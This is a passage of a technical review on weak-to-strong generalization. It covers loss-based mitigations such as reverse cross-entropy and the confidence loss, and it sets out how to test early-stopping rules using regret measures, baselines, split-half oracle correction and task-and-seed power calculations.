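General methods against overfitting helped even less. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither improved results significantly, and neither did LoRA, at any of the sizes they tried, or a running average of the student's weights. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels was no better than cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students worse at copying them, especially early in training, but didn't raise their final accuracy.

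These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers did not tune each method carefully. They also looked for higher accuracy, so they could have missed a method that slowed the decline without changing the score. Still, there is good reason to expect little from such methods, because they hinder memorising more than they hinder learning simple habits. Burns and colleagues add that their students were already poor at imitating weak labels, so regularisation might matter more for a student that imitates them well.

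### Newer methods

Several later methods also change the loss. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares its own approach with five altered losses, including one based on reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels. A closely related loss, reverse cross-entropy, swaps the roles of the two predictions in ordinary cross-entropy:

reverse cross-entropy = −f × log w − (1 − f) × log(1 − w)

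Reverse cross-entropy has much less effect than ordinary cross-entropy on a student that confidently disagrees with the weak label. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the weak label is 0.2, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the "yes" score down by 0.75 and reverse cross-entropy by only 0.07. When the student is undecided at 0.5, the two pushes are similar (0.30 and 0.35). The student should therefore keep correct answers it is already sure of for longer. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that reverse cross-entropy consistently did better than ordinary cross-entropy in tests with GPT-2 models, and that adding the confidence loss helped slightly.

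*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* uses a loss that combines the two kinds of cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence. Its experiments still use early stopping and as few epochs as possible, so it does not treat the loss as a replacement for stopping at the right time. *Trust Functions* instead filters the labels, using a small network that learns from internal activations which labels to trust.

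Other recent methods change what the student copies. *Allspark* (2026) describes one, Direct-OPD, that rewards the student for answers that became more likely when the weak model went through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the weak model after that training to its probability before. If the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69, and if it stayed at 0.6, the reward is zero. The student is therefore not rewarded for copying habits that the training left unchanged, but it is still rewarded for copying mistakes the weak model learned during the training.

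A limited literature search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that introduces a new mitigation method and reports true accuracy throughout weak-to-strong training. Oh and colleagues published the only recent curves it found, which show the decline, but they did not test a remedy. A better final score alone doesn't show whether a method reduced the drop after the peak or raised accuracy throughout and left the drop unchanged. For now, the confidence loss is the only one of these methods with a published measurement of its effect on stopping regret in weak-to-strong training.

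### Settings that still need true labels

Each of these methods replaces the choice of a stopping point with other settings to choose. The confidence loss needs a maximum for α, a warm-up period and an estimate of how common each answer is. ELR needs λ and β, and the two-stage method needs two thresholds. The number of weak labels can also be a setting, as in the linear models of Zeinalpour and Najafi. EleutherAI set α to 0.5, while *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* set it to 0.2 because a small batch makes the student's hard answers unreliable.

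Held-out weak labels are a bad way to choose α. The confidence loss works by lowering agreement with the supervisor, so choosing α for the highest agreement will tend to give α = 0, which is ordinary training. Burns and colleagues instead tuned their settings with true labels on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, then applied them to the rest. A researcher could do the same on easier problems with known answers, but the best settings may not transfer. In the DeepSeek results, the threshold that was best on GSM8K did worse than no filtering on MATH with the same models.

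Timing also matters, because a loss that preserves the student's correct answers also preserves its mistakes. For example, if the correct answer is "yes" and the weak label gives it a probability of 0.8, but the student's hard answer is "no", then with α = 0.75 the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and training reinforces the mistake. If each question is treated separately and the threshold is 0.5, a student can keep any answer, whatever the weak label, once α exceeds 0.5. For the largest students this happens after about 13% of training, or roughly a quarter of the way through the first of two epochs. A student that has not learned the task by then may keep its early guesses, and one that has already learned to copy the supervisor's errors may keep those.

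Repeated relabelling carries the same risk. EleutherAI warns that after many rounds the student might converge to whatever pattern is most natural to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

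## Testing a stopping rule before relying on it

Stopping rules also have settings, such as a patience, a window or a threshold. A researcher can tune these on tasks with known answers, then test the rule on other such tasks, keeping the true labels hidden until the rule has selected a checkpoint. The checkpoint study by Chang and colleagues is a good template for this design. They faced the same main difficulty of distinguishing real gains from lucky scores, although their students did not learn from weak labels.

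### Running the test

1. Divide the tasks with known answers into a development group, for tuning the rule, and a test group. The test tasks should resemble the real one in the gap between student and supervisor, the number of weak labels and the number of passes over them. Include some runs in which accuracy keeps rising, to expose rules that stop too early.
2. Before training starts, write down the rule and all its settings, including the smoothing, the treatment of ties and the earliest checkpoint it may choose.
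3. Train every student to the end and save checkpoints at equal intervals. A rule that halts training can be replayed on the saved scores afterwards, as Apicella and colleagues did with their patience rule.
4. Let the rule and the baselines choose, and record their choices.
5. Reveal the true labels once and score every checkpoint.

If someone changes the rule because of the results, those tasks become development tasks, and the new version needs testing on fresh ones. Even a few true labels can matter. In *Weaker Than You Think*, a handful per class was often enough for model selection to work, and the benefit usually levelled off at about 30.

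Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol for their commonsense runs before training and the choice of checkpoints before testing. Their main mathematics results are weaker evidence because they come from a new analysis of finished runs, whose outcomes already existed. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this development work. Holding back the largest model is worth copying, since the real task will probably involve a wider gap between supervisor and model than any of the tests.

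Reworded copies of a question should be kept together whenever the data is split. Chang and colleagues used 305 GSM8K validation examples that came from only 244 original questions. They also searched for near-duplicates between the training and test questions, and planted some duplicates to confirm that the search would find them.

### Baselines and measures

A useful rule should do better than three simple alternatives: keeping the last checkpoint, stopping after a fixed fraction of the run, and choosing the checkpoint that scores best on held-out weak labels. The researcher sets the fraction on the development tasks. A rule that always stops about halfway through may score well only because accuracy usually peaks there, and comparing it with the fixed-fraction baseline would reveal that.

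It is also useful to compare the rule with choosing a checkpoint at random, which has an expected accuracy equal to the average over all the checkpoints. In *Weaker Than You Think*, choosing training settings with weak validation labels did no better than choosing them at random, over eight tasks with five runs each. If a rule uses some true labels, such as those of planted examples, the test also needs two baselines. One is trained only on those true labels, and the other, from *Stronger Than You Think*, is trained first on the weak labels and then on the true ones.

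Suppose a run has a gap of 20 percentage points between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, and ten checkpoints 100 steps apart. True accuracy is 76% at step 100 and 79% at step 200. It peaks at 81% at step 400 and is within 0.3 points of that peak from step 300 to step 700. It then falls to 80%, 79% and 78% at steps 800, 900 and 1,000.

| Choice | Step | Distance from the oracle (steps) | Regret in accuracy (points) | Regret in PGR (points) |
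|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 700 | +300 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Rule B | 200 | −200 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Half of the run | 500 | +100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Held-out weak labels | 900 | +500 | 2.0 | 10 |
| End of training | 1,000 | +600 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Random checkpoint, on average | | | 1.4 | 7 |

Rule A stops further from the oracle than rule B but loses much less accuracy, because the accuracy curve is flat between steps 300 and 700. On a flat stretch, the oracle's position is also largely a matter of chance, since a few lucky answers can move it by hundreds of steps. A rule should therefore be judged by how much accuracy it loses. The signed distance is still useful for showing whether the rule tends to stop early or late. If runs differ in length, the distance should be expressed as a fraction of the run's length.

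PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The gap was about 21 points, so dividing by it multiplied the uncertainty by nearly five. With a gap of 5 points, the same uncertainty in accuracy would produce an uncertainty of 18 points in PGR.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports PGR values of 1,537.5% and −1,315.4% for reward models. If a student beat its supervisor by one percentage point, its PGR would be 1,537.5% only if the gap PGR divides by were about 0.07 points.

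The gap also has to be measured. If the supervisor scores 75% and the ceiling 80% on 1,000 questions, the gap has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 9 points. It makes sense to set a minimum gap in advance, perhaps 10 points, and to report only accuracy for tasks with a smaller gap. When summarising many tasks, dividing the total regret by the total gap keeps a single task with a tiny gap from dominating the result.

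### Why the oracle looks better than it is

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80, so the true regret of any choice is zero. On a test set of 1,000 questions, each measured accuracy again has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the apparent oracle would score about 82.4%, and every rule would seem to have a regret of about 2.4 points. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, that is 12 points of PGR, as large as many of the regrets the test is meant to measure.

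This is an upper limit for 20 equally good checkpoints, because it treats their scores as independent. In practice they all answer the same questions and so share much of their error. Only the questions that some checkpoints get right and others get wrong can create a false winner. If d is the share of questions on which two checkpoints differ in this way, and it is the same for every pair, the average overstatement is about

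1.87 × √(d / (2 × 1,000))

| Questions on which two checkpoints differ | Overstatement in accuracy (points) | Overstatement in PGR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (independent scores) | 2.4 | 12 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 3 |

More checkpoints and smaller test sets make the problem worse. Apicella and colleagues measured each gap from the best test score in the whole run. Their tabular runs lasted up to 20,000 epochs, and the test sets for the smallest datasets held only about 100 examples each. Part of the gaps they report must therefore be due to chance, but models from neighbouring epochs give such similar answers that nobody can tell how much from the published figures.

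Splitting the test set removes the upward bias in the oracle's accuracy. An evaluator can choose the oracle checkpoint on one half and measure its accuracy on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. The evaluator must score the rule's checkpoint on the same half as the oracle. When Chang and colleagues repeated this over 200 random splits of each test set, the best checkpoint's apparent gain over the last one almost disappeared.

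The split-half regret can be negative, because the checkpoint that did best on one half may do worse than the rule's choice on the other. These negative values should stay in the average, since replacing them with zeros would bring back the upward bias. Split-half scoring also tends to make the oracle look slightly too weak, because the truly best checkpoint is easier to miss with only half of the questions. On average, the true regret therefore lies between the split-half figure and the one from the full test set, so reporting both is best.

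Comparing the rule with a baseline avoids the problem, because the oracle's score cancels out. If the checkpoint a rule chooses is 1.2 points more accurate than the last checkpoint, that difference is the same however much chance raised the oracle's score. The rule must beat each baseline separately, because beating one doesn't guarantee beating another.

### How many tasks and seeds

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of the result was chance, but not whether the rule works on other tasks. Suppose the rule's advantage over a baseline varies between tasks with a standard deviation of s, and between seeds on the same task with a standard deviation of r. With K tasks and m seeds per task, the standard error of the average advantage is

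√(s²/K + r²/(K × m))

If s and r are both 2 points, 20 tasks with three seeds each give a standard error of 0.52 points, while 60 tasks with one seed each give 0.37. Both designs take 60 runs, so adding tasks reduces the standard error more than adding seeds does. Two or three seeds per task are still useful for checking whether the rule's choice is stable.

A test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage if its standard error is no more than about 1/2.8 of that advantage. With three seeds per task and the same spreads, detecting a 2-point advantage takes at least 11 tasks, and a 1-point advantage takes about 42. If the gap is 20 points, a 1-point advantage is 5 points of PGR, roughly what stopping on held-out weak labels gained in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues. These spreads are assumptions, so a researcher should estimate them from the development tasks.

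Chang and colleagues had 60 mathematics runs but only 19 configurations, meaning combinations of model, task and training settings. To calculate confidence intervals, they randomly sampled configurations and kept all the seeds of each one together. Treating the 60 runs as independent would probably have made the intervals too narrow. They treated an interval that included zero as inconclusive, not as evidence that two rules were equally good. A small test that finds no difference between a rule and its baseline should also be treated as inconclusive.

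An average can hide large losses on particular tasks. Choosing by labelled accuracy did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and worse in the other 10. With only 20 tasks, a 95th percentile like the one Apicella and colleagues report would depend on one or two tasks, so printing the result for every task is simpler.

### Warning signs in a live run

The real task has no true labels to check against, but some measurements can still show that a training run or a stopping rule is going wrong.

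| Warning sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new inputs exceeds the supervisor's estimated accuracy | If the estimate is right, the models share some mistakes | Whether the student copied them or finds the same questions hard |
| The student abandons answers it gave confidently early on and adopts the supervisor's | The weak labels are changing its answers | Which answers were right |
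| Agreement is much higher on the training labels than on held-out weak labels | The student is memorising individual labels | Whether it is copying systematic mistakes, which raises both figures |
| The student more often gives contradictory answers | At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong | Whether consistent answers are true |
| The student's internal activations keep moving away from their values before fine-tuning | Training is still changing the student | Whether the changes help |
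| The rule picks very different checkpoints for different seeds | The choice depends partly on chance | Whether a stable choice would be good |
| The rule picks the first or last checkpoint | The rule found no turning point inside the run | Whether accuracy had no peak there or the rule missed it |

Several of these signs follow from properties that Burns and colleagues suggest measuring without true labels. A well-trained student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, should not have to change much to do the task, and should answer consistently. A contradiction test might ask the student whether a program is safe and, separately, whether it is dangerous. But a student that has learned to predict what people would say can give wrong answers and still pass this test, as long as those people are consistently wrong.

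The evidence on internal changes comes from Le and colleagues, who penalised the student when its activations moved away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalised students did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which covered gains on the training dataset and on other datasets. This suggests that large changes can be harmful, but the researchers did not use the size of the change to decide when to stop training.

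The researcher should record all these signs during the test runs, where true labels later show which runs had gone wrong. For example, a sign that appears in 18 of 20 bad runs but also in 12 of 20 good ones is too common in good runs to be much use. The researcher also has to decide before the live run how to respond to each sign, such as by returning to an earlier checkpoint or not using the student at all, because it is tempting to explain a sign away once it appears.

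### Whether success carries over to the real task

Success on test tasks is some evidence that a stopping rule will work on a task nobody can check. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall in both reward modelling and the language tasks, so the pattern does not depend on one kind of data. A rule that also works on tasks and model families not used to develop it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one dataset. If regret stays low in tests with increasingly large gaps between supervisor and student, there is more reason to expect it to stay low when the gap is somewhat larger still.

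One objection is that the student may have met the answers to the test tasks, or to similar questions, during pre-training, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Knowledge that people have never written down may be harder to draw out, so the best checkpoint might come later than in the tests. They did find that weak-to-strong gains don't require such leakage. When AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised models that had learned from images without class labels, the students became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. But that experiment doesn't show that a stopping rule would find the student's best checkpoint without leakage.

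Tasks with known answers also tend to be easier than those without. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, average accuracy across all the test puzzles improved, but accuracy on the hard ones didn't. Likewise, a checkpoint that looks best on ordinary questions may be no better than other checkpoints on the hard questions that matter most.

Le and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a choice that looks good on one dataset can be a bad one on another that seems closely related. They trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on the dataset it was trained for and by 4.69 points on a second, but fell 2.61 points short of it on a third. A Llama student trained with a different method finished 15.67 points below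 its supervisor on the dataset it was trained for, but 9.95 and 6.25 points above it on two others. These results compare final models, so they don't measure how well a stopping rule carries over.

A stopping rule's settings may carry over to a new task even less well than the rule itself. In Oh and colleagues' theorem for abundant data, the bound on the early stopping time is inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the easy clue's strength, so a clue twice as strong would cut the bound to a quarter. A number of steps that worked on the test tasks could be far off on the real one. Stopping after a fixed fraction of the run has the same weakness unless the run's length changes in proportion to the right stopping time.

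The hardest objection to answer is that human mistakes may be very easy for future models to imitate, so a rule could pass every test with model supervisors and still stop training too late with human ones. Burns and colleagues suggest studying this by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. More generally, people without the relevant training could label questions that experts can answer. The weak labels would contain real human mistakes, and the experts' answers could stay hidden until the rule had been used to pick a stopping point. This test would cover only questions that some people can answer, but it would show whether a rule tuned on model supervisors also works with human ones.
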